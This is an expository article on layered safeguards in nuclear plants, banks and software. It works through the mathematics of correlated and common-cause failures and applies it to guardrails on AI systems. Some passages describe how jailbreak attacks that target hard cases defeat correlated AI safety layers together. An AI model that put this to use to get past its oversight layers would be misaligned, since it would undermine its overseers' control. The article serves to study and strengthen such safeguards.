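# Layered safeguards and limits on reliance on any one of them, in banks, engineered systems and AI

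## What layers, buffers and limits do

Defence in depth is the use of several safeguards against the same harm, so that the harm occurs only if more than one fails. Each safeguard is a layer, such as an alarm, a relief valve, a second signature on a payment, or a filter on the output of an AI system. Nuclear plants, chemical works, banks and AI developers all use layers because none of them has a single safeguard dependable enough to rely on alone. But layers can fail together, and ten layers that always fail together protect no better than one. Engineers and bank regulators therefore also limit how much any one layer may count in a safety analysis, and they keep reserves and set ceilings to reduce the damage when the layers fail anyway. How far these measures can bound a risk when failures are correlated is hard to determine, and depends on details of the layers that are easy to get wrong.

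### Where defence in depth comes from

"Defence in depth" was originally a military term for using several lines of defence, one behind the other, to delay an attacker, instead of putting everything into one strong line. Nuclear engineers adopted the idea in the 1950s. In *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, a history written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) trace it to a letter of 14 March 1956 from W. F. Libby, acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, to Senator Bourke Hickenlooper. Libby did not use the term, but he set out three tasks: recognise every accident that could release unsafe amounts of radioactive material, design and run the reactor so that such accidents are acceptably improbable, and contain and isolate the reactor so that the public is safe if one happens anyway.

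The definition never quite settled. In its glossary, the Commission calls for independent and redundant layers, so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon", while in its strategic plan it describes successive compensatory measures. Drouin and colleagues point out that the difference leaves room for dispute over whether a system with several redundant trains of equipment (parallel sets that do the same job) is one layer or several. Anyone who multiplies the layers' failure probabilities has to decide this to know how many numbers to multiply.

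The fullest statement of layered safeguards in nuclear plants is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by a group of experts who advised the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It divides a plant's protection into five levels, each of which takes effect if the one before it fails.

| Level | Task | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, good construction and operation |
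| 2 | Detect failures and bring the plant back to normal | Control and protection systems, surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Engineered safety systems, accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Extra equipment, accident management |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release of radiation | Emergency response outside the plant |

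The agency still builds its reviews on the same five levels in the IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024).

The scheme depends on the levels being independent, and the 1996 group recognized that they sometimes are not. A fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and also disable the equipment meant to deal with it. For some events, such as the sudden rupture of the reactor's pressure vessel, independent levels are not feasible, so designers rely on several precautions within the design itself: better materials, regular inspection and wider margins. The group also held that having other layers does not justify running a plant without one of them, even temporarily.

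### Reason's Swiss cheese model

The five levels describe a plant as its designers intend it to work. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) asked how such well-defended systems fail. He examined disasters of the 1980s, including the chemical leak at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the explosion at Chernobyl, and concluded that each had several causes, all of them necessary and none sufficient by itself to breach the defences. Many of these causes had been present long before the accidents.

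Reason distinguished active failures from latent failures. Active failures are slips and violations by operators, pilots or nurses, and they have an immediate effect. Latent failures are decisions by designers, managers and regulators whose damage appears only when some local event triggers it. He drew on a study by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that found 387 root causes behind 180 significant events reported in 1983 and 1984. He judged that people had created at least 92% of the causes, but that operators had initiated only about 8%.

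Reason (2000), in *Human error*, pictured each layer as a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and shifting. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

The picture is loose, as its critics complain, but it shows two things that a list of levels does not. The first is that layers change over time, so one that passed its last test may have a hole in it today. The second is that holes in different layers can have the same origin. Reason's list of latent conditions includes understaffing, time pressure and inadequate equipment, and a single decision to cut staff could easily produce tired operators, late maintenance and ignored alarms all at once. The holes would then line up much more often than chance would suggest. Chernobyl is an extreme case. The test plan required the operators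 to switch off the emergency core cooling system, and as the reactor became unstable they went on to disable its remaining defences. These were separate layers on paper, but the same people disabled them for the same test. Engineers call the failure of two or more layers from one shared cause a common-cause failure.

Reason argued that elaborate layers of defence make a system hard for its operators to understand, because they spend most of their time watching automatic equipment and are increasingly remote from the process.

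### Barriers lower the chance, buffers and limits cap the damage

Risk depends on how likely a harm is and how large it would be, and different measures act on each. A barrier, such as a relief valve, an automatic shutdown or a credit check on a borrower, makes the harm less likely. A buffer or an exposure limit reduces the damage from a failure without changing its probability. In the nuclear scheme, the evacuation plan at level 5 doesn't make an accident less likely, while level 4 acts partly on the probability of harm and partly on its size.

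An exposure limit sets a ceiling in advance on what an institution can lose if one counterparty or linked group fails. A buffer allows the institution to survive a loss but does not make the loss smaller.

A firm that relies only on barriers depends on its estimate of how often they fail. Suppose its barriers are expected to let through a loss of 1,000 once in a hundred years, an average of 10 a year. If they fail ten times as often as estimated, the average is 100 a year, and the firm may learn this only from the losses. If a limit keeps the amount at stake to 50, the firm cannot lose more than that in one failure, however wrong the estimate is, provided it has counted its exposure correctly.

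Relying on buffers alone is no better, because a buffer is finite and frequent failures use it up faster than anyone can refill it. Money also cannot make up for some harms, above all deaths. The IAEA group gave an engineering reason for putting prevention first as well. A plant generally performs worse once it has left normal conditions, so measures taken after that tend to be less effective and less predictable. But the group did not consider prevention enough, and neither did Reason, who held that efforts to reduce errors will never wholly succeed, so systems must be able to tolerate errors and contain the damage.

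### The multiplication rule

The usual measure of a barrier is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when it is needed. For a relief valve, a demand is a rise in pressure that the valve has to release. If the valve stuck shut on 10 of 1,000 such occasions, its estimated probability of failure on demand is 0.01. How often it fails per year also depends on how often demands occur. With two demands a year, this valve would fail when needed about once in fifty years.

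Suppose that several layers stand against the same demand, that any one of them is enough to stop the harm, and that their failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of another neither more nor less likely. Then the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances:

$$P(\text{all fail}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the protection from layered safeguards depends on whether their failures are independent. It gives the example of ten techniques for keeping an AI system safe, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the probability is one in ten, the same as with a single technique.

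The two answers differ by a factor of a billion, and no one can tell which applies from the record of any one technique. Dung and Mai also mention a single technique that fails one time in a hundred. It is far less safe than the independent set of ten, but ten times safer than the perfectly correlated set. Real layers mostly fall between these extremes, and engineers use formulas for partly dependent failures to assess them. Still, the example shows that knowing only the number of layers reveals almost nothing about the risk.

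The IAEA group nonetheless made a strong argument for layers. When several levels are independent, each needs only moderate reliability, and moderate failure rates can be observed. To check that a single layer fails only one time in a million, a designer would need to see it called on millions of times. Three independent layers that each fail one time in a hundred give the same figure on paper, and a few hundred tests of each can show whether its failure rate is plausible.

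That is a real gain, but it is easy to overlook that it still depends on a claim nobody can test directly. The claim is now that three layers are independent, rather than that one layer is reliable, and testing each layer separately gives no evidence of independence. The same group listed common-cause effects and software reliability among the things that are difficult to assess by probabilistic methods, and asked designers to limit their influence by other means.

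### A bank's balance sheet

Banks use buffers and limits the most systematically, and a balance sheet helps explain how. It has two sides, whose totals are always equal. One side lists the bank's assets, meaning what it owns, which is mostly loans. The other shows where the money came from: deposits and other borrowing, which the bank must repay, and capital, which it does not have to repay.

A bank with assets of 1,000 and capital of 60, in any unit, might hold the mix of assets below.

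| Assets | | Sources of funds | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 200 | Deposits and other borrowing | 940 |
| Mortgages | 600 | Capital | 60 |
| Business loans | 200 | | |
| Total | 1,000 | Total | 1,000 |

All 60 of the bank's capital is common equity Tier 1 (CET1), the strictest class, which consists of shareholders' equity and similar funds that absorb losses first. The broader class, Tier 1, adds some other instruments, but this bank has issued none, so its Tier 1 capital is also 60. Regulators also multiply the amount of each asset by a factor for its riskiness. With factors of 0 for the cash and bonds, one half for the mortgages and 1 for the business loans, the bank has risk-weighted assets of 0 + 300 + 200 = 500. Capital ratios compare the 60 with figures such as risk-weighted assets.

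Capital is a source of funding, which the bank has already spent on loans and bonds along with the depositors' money. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, therefore warns against saying that a bank "holds" capital, as if it lay in a vault. Capital protects depositors because shareholders have no claim to repayment. Suppose a bank has assets of 1,000, debts of 940 and capital of 60. If loans worth 40 go bad, assets fall to 960 and capital to 20. The shareholders bear the loss, and the bank carries on. If loans worth 70 go bad, assets fall to 930, less than the 940 the bank owes. The bank is then balance-sheet insolvent and cannot repay everyone, however long they wait.

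Some borrowers default every year, and a bank should cover these expected losses with the interest it charges rather than with capital. In the primer's example, a bank lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects 5 of them to repay nothing, so it needs interest of slightly more than 5% to get its £100 back. Capital is for losses beyond what the bank expected. One reason Farag and colleagues give for such losses is that banks may underestimate the likelihood that many borrowers default at the same time. The multiplication rule can likewise underestimate the likelihood that several safety layers fail together.

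A bank can also fail while its assets exceed its debts. Suppose depositors and other lenders ask the example bank for 250 this week. It has 200 in cash and bonds, and its mortgages will not fall due for years. Unless it can quickly borrow or sell loans, it defaults, even though its capital of 60 is intact on paper. Farag and colleagues call this cash-flow insolvency. Capital does not protect against it, because capital is not cash. A bank protects itself by holding assets it can quickly turn into money and by borrowing from lenders who cannot all withdraw their money at once.

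So a bank needs two buffers against two kinds of failure, and the buffers are not independent. If it raises the missing 50 by selling loans with a book value of 60, it loses 10 of its capital. News of the loss may then prompt more depositors to leave. *Measuring the stability of the banking system* (Covi and Škrinjarić, 2025) models this loop for British banks. *Beyond the sum of its parts*, a summary of the work published by SUERF, puts the average chance that a bank defaults within a year at 0.7%. It attributes about a third of the default risk to amplification, meaning the effects of balance-sheet constraints and of the banks' own reactions to a shock. These estimates come from one model of one country's banks, but an analyst who sized the two buffers separately would have left out that third of the risk.

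An exposure limit addresses another weakness of the example bank. If one business owed the bank 80 and repaid nothing, the loss would wipe out its capital of 60. If the bank lends at most 15 to any one borrower, a single default costs it no more than a quarter of its capital, and it takes more than four such defaults to make the bank insolvent. Here again, the likelihood of that many borrowers defaulting together depends on whether their defaults share a cause.

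### The order of work

Someone building or judging a set of safeguards does best to start by estimating the chance that all the layers fail on the same demand, and how much of that chance comes from shared causes. The estimate requires measurements, from joint tests of the layers or from records of past failures. If the measured chance of joint failure is too high, the next step is to replace layers that fail for the same reasons with layers that work by different means. Measurement can't remove all the uncertainty, so the analyst then caps each layer's credit, the reduction in risk attributed to it, however good its own record looks. Some chance of total failure remains, and its true size is unknown, so capital and liquid assets have to be large enough, and exposure limits tight enough, to cope with such a failure.

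## Calculating the chance that all layers fail together

An analyst who cannot show that the layers fail independently needs a formula other than the multiplication rule. Which formula to use depends on how much the analyst knows about how the layers fail together. Below, $\varepsilon_j$ is the probability of failure on demand of layer $j$, and harm still requires every layer to fail.

### With no information about dependence

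All the layers can fail together only on occasions when the best one fails, so the joint probability cannot exceed the best layer's own:

$$P(\text{all fail}) \le \min_j \varepsilon_j$$

In *SAGE*, a design for guardrails around generative AI systems, Eslamimehr (2026) proves this bound without assuming anything about dependence. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, prescribes it for any two controls not shown to be independent, together with a lower limit of $\max(0,\ \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 - 1)$. The lower limit is zero unless the two layers' failure probabilities add up to more than 1, in which case their failures must sometimes overlap.

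If two layers each fail 1% of the time, the probability that both fail together is between 0 and 0.01. It would be 0.0001 if the failures were independent, but the two failure rates alone give no reason to assume independence. An analyst who has to be on the safe side must use 0.01, which treats the second layer as if it adds no protection. That is too pessimistic for layers that work in different ways, but it is exactly right for two copies of one program, since any input that defeats one copy defeats the other.

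Even this bound requires a reliable estimate of the best layer's failure probability. By the rule in *R-BED*, 299 trials without a failure support a probability below 0.01 at 95% confidence, and 2,995 support a probability below 0.001, if the trials are independent and resemble real operation.

### Two layers with a known correlation

The correlation coefficient ρ measures how far two layers fail on the same occasions. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For two layers, the two failure probabilities and ρ determine the joint probability exactly:

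$$P(\text{both fail}) = \varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2 + \rho\sqrt{\varepsilon_1(1-\varepsilon_1)\,\varepsilon_2(1-\varepsilon_2)}$$

If two layers each have a 1% chance of failing and the correlation between their failures is ρ = 0.1, the chance that both fail is 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0099 = 0.00109, about eleven times what it would be if they failed independently. A correlation of 0.1 would count as weak in most fields, but here it accounts for about nine tenths of the joint failures.

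| ρ | Chance that both fail, at 1% each | Multiple of the independent figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.00109 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 0.00307 | 31 |
| 0.75 | 0.00753 | 75 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

Correlations of 0.3 to 0.75 are realistic for AI safeguards, judging by an earlier measurement that *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites.

The same correlation raises the joint failure probability further above the product of the individual probabilities when the layers are more reliable. If each layer fails only 0.1% of the time and ρ is still 0.1, the joint probability is 0.000101, about a hundred times the product. When each layer's failure probability ε is small, the product is negligible and the joint probability is roughly ρε. A second layer with a correlation of 0.1 then cuts the risk about tenfold, however good the two layers are.

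ρ can also be small when one layer fails every time another does, if their failure rates differ. Suppose one layer fails 1% of the time and a second fails 10% of the time, including every time the first fails. The second layer then adds no protection to the first, yet ρ is only 0.30.

Correlations between pairs of layers also don't determine the chance that three layers fail together. If three layers each have a 1% chance of failing and no two are correlated, the chance that all three fail can be anywhere from zero to one in 10,000. Under full independence it would be one in a million. It reaches one in 10,000 if the third layer fails every time the other two fail together.

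*CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots from attack, uses a shortcut for any number of layers. It multiplies the layers' failure probabilities together, raises the product to the power 1 − ρ, and multiplies the result by the weakest layer's failure probability to the power ρ. This gives the probability for independent layers at ρ = 0 and the weakest layer's failure probability at ρ = 1, but between those values it can differ greatly from the exact formula. For two layers that each fail 1% of the time, with ρ = 0.1, it gives 0.00016, about a seventh of the true 0.00109. An analyst who uses an ordinary correlation coefficient as ρ can therefore get an estimate several times too low.

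### A shared cause that defeats every layer

A correlation shows that layers tend to fail together, but not why. An engineer can often name the cause, such as a power cut that stops every pump or a mistake in the specification that every team used. Suppose such a cause is present with probability γ per demand, and that without it the layers fail independently with probabilities $\varepsilon_j$.

The demands then fall into two groups. A share γ of them comes with the shared cause, and the worst that can happen there is that every layer fails every time, which contributes γ × 1. On the remaining 1 − γ the layers are independent and the multiplication rule applies. Adding the two contributions gives the bound that Eslamimehr uses for AI guardrails:

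$$P(\text{all fail}) \le \gamma + (1-\gamma)\prod_j \varepsilon_j$$

If three layers each have a 1% chance of failing and γ = 0.001, the bound is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or about one in 1,000. The multiplication rule alone would give one in a million.

| Layers at 1% each | If independent | Bound with γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01099 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00110 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.001001 |
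| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100001 |

A second layer is worth having, but a third lowers the bound by only about 9%, and a fourth by 0.1%. Making each of three layers ten times more reliable would hardly change the bound. Cutting γ to 0.0001 with the same three layers lowers it to 0.000101.

So adding layers of this sort cannot bring the certified risk below γ. To certify a target δ, an analyst needs γ to be at most δ and the product of the layers' failure probabilities to be at most (δ − γ)/(1 − γ). Three layers that each fail one time in thirty would meet a target of one in 10,000 if γ were half the target, but if γ were 0.001, even perfect layers would not meet it.

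The bound assumes that the shared cause makes every layer fail. If a layer sometimes survives it, the true risk is lower than γ. But an analyst who knows only γ and the separate failure rates can't certify a lower risk, because the same figures would fit a system whose layers all fail under the cause.

A new layer does help if the shared cause cannot affect it. Suppose a fourth layer works by different means and catches nine in ten of the demands on which the shared cause defeats the other three. The cause then defeats all four layers on only one demand in 10,000, so the fourth layer has lowered γ itself. Eslamimehr uses the bound as a formal argument for choosing AI safeguards that differ in vendor, training data and kind of input.

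Causes that defeat only some of the layers also raise the risk, though they don't set a minimum for it. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 demands, a shared cause defeats two of the three layers and leaves the last with its usual 1% failure rate. This adds 0.00001 to the chance that all three fail, which is ten times the figure from simply multiplying their failure rates.

The $\varepsilon_j$ in this bound are failure probabilities when the shared cause is absent, but a layer's ordinary record also includes failures from the shared cause. With γ = 0.001, a layer that fails 1% of the time overall fails about 0.9% of the time when the shared cause is absent, so the correction is small. A layer that fails 0.1% of the time overall would never fail except through the shared cause, so its $\varepsilon_j$ would be zero.

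### The beta factor

Reliability engineers usually express the same idea as a ratio called the beta factor, β. This is the probability that, if one channel has failed, the others have failed with it from a common cause. A channel is one of several parallel sets of equipment, and counts here as a layer. If the layers are equally reliable, γ = βε. A failure probability of 1% and a β of 0.1 give γ = 0.001, the value in the example above. The probability that two such layers both fail is about 0.0011, much the same as with a correlation of 0.1.

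A ratio is convenient because an engineer can borrow it from similar equipment, while γ is specific to one system. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites a 1981 British report by Bourne and colleagues, who claimed to have some data for ratios between 0.07 and 0.4. They considered a system that works as long as two of its three components do, and asked how reliable each component must be if the system may fail only once in 1,000 times. If failures were independent, a component failure probability of 0.018 would be low enough. When they allowed for common causes, that probability had to be about 0.005.

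The weak point is the assumption that β stays the same when the layers improve. If a manufacturer makes each component ten times more reliable, a constant β implies that common-cause failures also become ten times rarer. With a constant γ, they remain as frequent as before, and β rises from 0.1 to 1. Littlewood saw a case for either view, since better testing may remove shared faults along with the rest, or shared faults may be different in kind and remain. He found little hard evidence for either, in hardware or software.

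*CivicShield* applies β to AI safeguards. It follows IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, and caps the common-cause term for two defences at β times the smaller of their failure probabilities. Training each defence to block more attacks therefore lowers the calculated common-cause risk, even if the training does nothing to stop the attacks that defeat both.

### Why separately built versions fail together

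Layers can also fail together without an identifiable shared event, when nothing connects them except the problem they are solving. Software engineers encountered this in multi-version programming, where separate teams write programs to the same specification, hoping to make different mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that even if the teams never communicate, their programs will generally fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

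Their model starts from all the programs that competent teams might write. For any demand $x$, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on it. This is the difficulty of the demand. The failure probability $p$ of a randomly chosen program is the average difficulty over all demands. Now choose two programs separately. On a given demand $x$ they fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the demands gives

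$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Here $E$ means the average over demands, and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between demands. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all demands that can occur are equally hard, so the layers can fail independently only in that case.

Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each version has an independent 50% chance of failing on a hard demand and never fails on the others. Each version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, which is a hundred times the 0.000025 obtained by multiplying their separate failure probabilities. The second version has a 0.5% chance of failing on a random demand, but if the first has failed, the demand must be hard, so the second version's chance of failing is 50%.

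Whether versions fail independently depends on how much difficulty varies from one demand to another, not on how high it is. If every demand defeated each version half the time, the versions would be very unreliable but would still fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee warned against taking rare coincident failures as a sign of independence.

In this example, each extra version halves the joint failure probability. If the versions failed independently, each would reduce it 200-fold. If some demands defeat every possible version, the joint failure probability eventually levels off as versions are added, and the share of such demands serves as γ in the common-cause bound.

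Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions a system would need if it followed the majority of their outputs. They assumed that almost 99% of demands cause no program to fail and that the very hardest cause one program in ten to fail, so that a single version fails about twice in 10,000 demands. To get its failure probability below one in a billion, the system would need five versions if they failed independently, but seventeen under Eckhardt and Lee's model. They invented this distribution of difficulty because nobody had data on it, but it was hardly extreme.

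The argument also applies to hardware. Littlewood describes a model by Hughes (1987) in which operating conditions replace demands. If one of two identical emergency pumps has failed to start, conditions are probably stressful for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. There is some evidence that AI systems also fit the pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which 48 programs written by AI coding agents had substantial failures in common. The jailbreak-defence correlations above also almost disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty.

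That last result does not remove the joint failures. In the example, if an attacker finds the hard 1% of demands and sends only those, each of two versions fails half the time, independently of the other. The correlation between their failures is then zero, but the chance that both fail is 0.25, a hundred times what it was under ordinary use.

### Layers that find different things hard

In Eckhardt and Lee's model the teams work separately, but nobody makes them work differently. Littlewood and Miller took that further step in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Suppose one team must use method A and another method B, for instance different programming languages and different ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure probability becomes

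$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, deliberately diverse layers can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The earlier example shows how much the chance of joint failure depends on the overlap between the demands that cause A-versions to fail and those that cause B-versions to fail. Suppose A-versions fail half the time on 1% of demands, and B-versions fail half the time on a possibly different 1%.

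| Share of A's hard demands that are also hard for B | Chance that both fail | Multiple of the independent figure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0025 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.00125 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.00025 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.000025 | 1 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

If the two methods' versions failed independently, only 1% of their hard cases would overlap. Even if the methods differed on nine tenths of their hard cases, which would be a good result, their versions would still fail together ten times as often as the multiplication rule predicts.

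Littlewood applied the same mathematics to hardware, using a small set of invented failure records. The estimated probability of failure was 0.066 for a pair made of one A-component and one B-component, 0.091 for two A-components and 0.076 for two B-components. The mixed pair was the least likely to fail, but multiplying its components' separate failure probabilities, which assumes they fail independently, would have given 0.029, less than half the estimate.

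Diversity can also make a system less reliable if the second method is worse. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that a manager might pick method B because its hard cases differ from A's, but get programs so unreliable that an A–B pair fails more often than two A-programs. The general argument for mixing methods holds when there is no reason to prefer two A-programs to two B-programs, or the reverse.

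Neither model lets a designer calculate the chance that all versions of a new piece of software will fail together. Estimating θ for even one demand would take many separately written programs, and real projects have only two or three. Littlewood and colleagues also saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. They concluded that two versions that each fail one time in 1,000 do not make a system that fails one time in a million, and that someone has to measure the system itself. Hardware engineers are better off because they may have records of many identical components under a range of conditions.

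### What the bounds for AI guardrails and agents need

Several 2026 papers apply these bounds to AI systems, and they reach different conclusions about correlation because they count different things as a failure. Eslamimehr treats correlation as the main danger. Eslamimehr's detectors all look for the same misuse, which gets through only if every detector misses it. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, hold that a calculation that ignores positive correlation errs on the side of caution. They describe an agent, such as a robot in a care home, that is unsafe if any one of its layers fails. The layers check different things: whether the agent's plan respects instructions and rules, whether it may act in its surroundings, and whether its movements are safe.

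*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example of two steps that each fail 5% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 0.0975 and the chance that both fail is 0.0025. With a positive correlation, these become 0.0833 and 0.0167. The correlation makes the steps more likely to fail together, which lowers the risk if any one failure does harm and raises it if harm requires both.

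Not knowing how far the layers' failures are linked therefore matters much less when every layer has to work. For the chance that all three work, the simplest lower bound in Bensalem and colleagues is the sum of the layers' probabilities of working, minus 2. If each layer works 99% of the time, the bound is 0.97, compared with 0.9703 if the layers are independent. If the three layers instead back each other up, the chance that all of them fail could be as high as one in 100, compared with one in a million if they are independent.

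Their second bound is wrong as printed. It adds to the first bound, for each pair of layers, the chance that both fail. They present the result as a minimum for the probability of safety, but it is a maximum. If three layers each work 90% of the time and always fail together, the agent is safe 90% of the time, but the formula gives 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 = 1, or certain safety.

| Source | Harm occurs if | Formula | Inputs |
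|---|---|---|---|
| *R-BED*, Eslamimehr | all layers fail | smallest $\varepsilon_j$, as an upper bound | a failure rate for each layer |
| Eslamimehr | both of two layers fail | $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$ plus the correlation term, exact | two failure rates and ρ |
| Eslamimehr | all layers fail | $\gamma + (1-\gamma)\prod\varepsilon_j$, as an upper bound | γ, and each layer's failure rate without the shared cause |
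| *CivicShield* | both of two layers fail | β times the smaller failure rate, for the common-cause term | two failure rates and β |
| *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification* | either of two steps fails | $p_1 + p_2$ minus the chance that both fail, exact | two failure rates and the joint rate |
| Bensalem and colleagues | any of three layers fails | sum of the success rates minus 2, as a lower bound on safety | a success rate for each layer |
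| Bensalem and colleagues | any of three layers fails | product of conditional success rates, exact | each layer's success rate when the layers before it have worked |

Separate tests of each layer are enough only for the bounds that ignore dependence. Every tighter bound needs at least one number about the layers in combination, and Bensalem and colleagues concede that no one can derive such numbers for an AI agent by analysis, because the same instruction may produce a different plan each time. Eslamimehr therefore treats γ as a quantity to measure in attack exercises before release. If the full set of layers completes 2,995 representative trials without a joint failure, the chance of joint failure is below 0.001 at 95% confidence, whatever the dependence between the layers. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million trials.

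## Measuring how often layers fail together

The tighter formulas need a value for the correlation, for β or for γ, which an analyst can estimate from a controlled experiment, from records of past failures, or from tests that run all the layers on the same cases. An estimate made for one system can't safely be used for another, and even a small error can be costly, as the rating of mortgage securities before 2008 showed.

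### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known experiment, reported in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as advocates of multi-version programming had assumed. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random test cases, which differed between versions so that a common test would not filter out shared faults.

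All 27 versions then ran on the same million random cases. A version failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a 28th program, which had already come through several million tests. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that reworks the data. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

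The tenfold excess understates the problem because a case where eight versions fail counts only once. If each pair of versions that fails together is counted separately, the published tables contain 4,550 joint failures, compared with about 128 expected if the versions failed independently. This 36-fold excess is more relevant to someone who picks two versions at random and relies on them. The number of joint failures also varied greatly between pairs.

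| Pair of versions | Failures of each | Joint failures if independent | Joint failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 7 and 14 | 71 and 1,368 | 0.1 | 71 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 |
| 8 and 24 | 323 and 260 | 0.1 | 0 |

Version 20 failed on every case that version 8 failed on, although students at different universities wrote them. Adding version 20 as a backup would therefore have covered none of version 8's failures, while adding version 24 would have covered all of them. The separate failure rates of versions 20 and 24 do not show which is the better backup.

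About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not in limited-precision arithmetic. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those cases. The specification was clear on these points, but they were easy to get wrong, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's model.

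The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had worked for less than a year outside their studies. It refutes independence of failures as a default assumption, but it doesn't show how strongly failures are correlated in other software.

### The dispute, and a test on AI coding agents

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of multi-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the students in the experiment had programmed casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was so small that it left little room for different solutions. In their own study of six flight-control programs, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

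In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not reported how often its versions failed together. They also denied that their own programs were poor. Their versions failed on 0.07% of cases on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they acknowledged that the UCLA cases may have been chosen for difficulty. Their best evidence was a NASA study of 20 programs written using a method close to UCLA's. A group that included one of the critics analysed the failures in that study and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

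A stricter process might make versions fail together less often. Knight and Leveson replied that only a controlled comparison could show this, and that nobody had done one. They did not claim that voting is useless. In their experiment, a vote among three versions failed on about 0.004% of cases, about 17 times less often than an average single version. The tables imply that the rate would have been about 0.0001% if the failures had been independent.

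*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Forty-eight programs passed the 200-case screen. Two or more of them failed together in 429 of a million further cases, compared with 115 expected.

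That result is no milder than the 1986 one. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for three, a threefold gain. If failures had been independent, an average trio would have failed about 0.3 times in the million cases. Joint failures were few, but each must have involved a large share of the programs. Using different programming languages hardly helped. Shape of Code counts 426 cases on which at least two Pascal programs failed, and 424 each for Python and Rust. There were only 429 such cases in all, so at least 416 of them caused two or more programs to fail in every language.

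Ron and colleagues nonetheless recommend the method, because 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. They trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. To find a good trio, users have to test programs together.

### Records of failures in plants

Hardware engineers can learn from equipment that has been in service for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Idaho National Laboratory keep a database of common-cause failures at American reactors, and the International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE), under the Nuclear Energy Agency, pools data on such failures from several countries. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, has reviewed maintenance records of safety equipment in the oil and gas industry. Analysts search such records for the cause of each event and for what the failed components had in common, such as a design,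 a maintenance procedure or a location.

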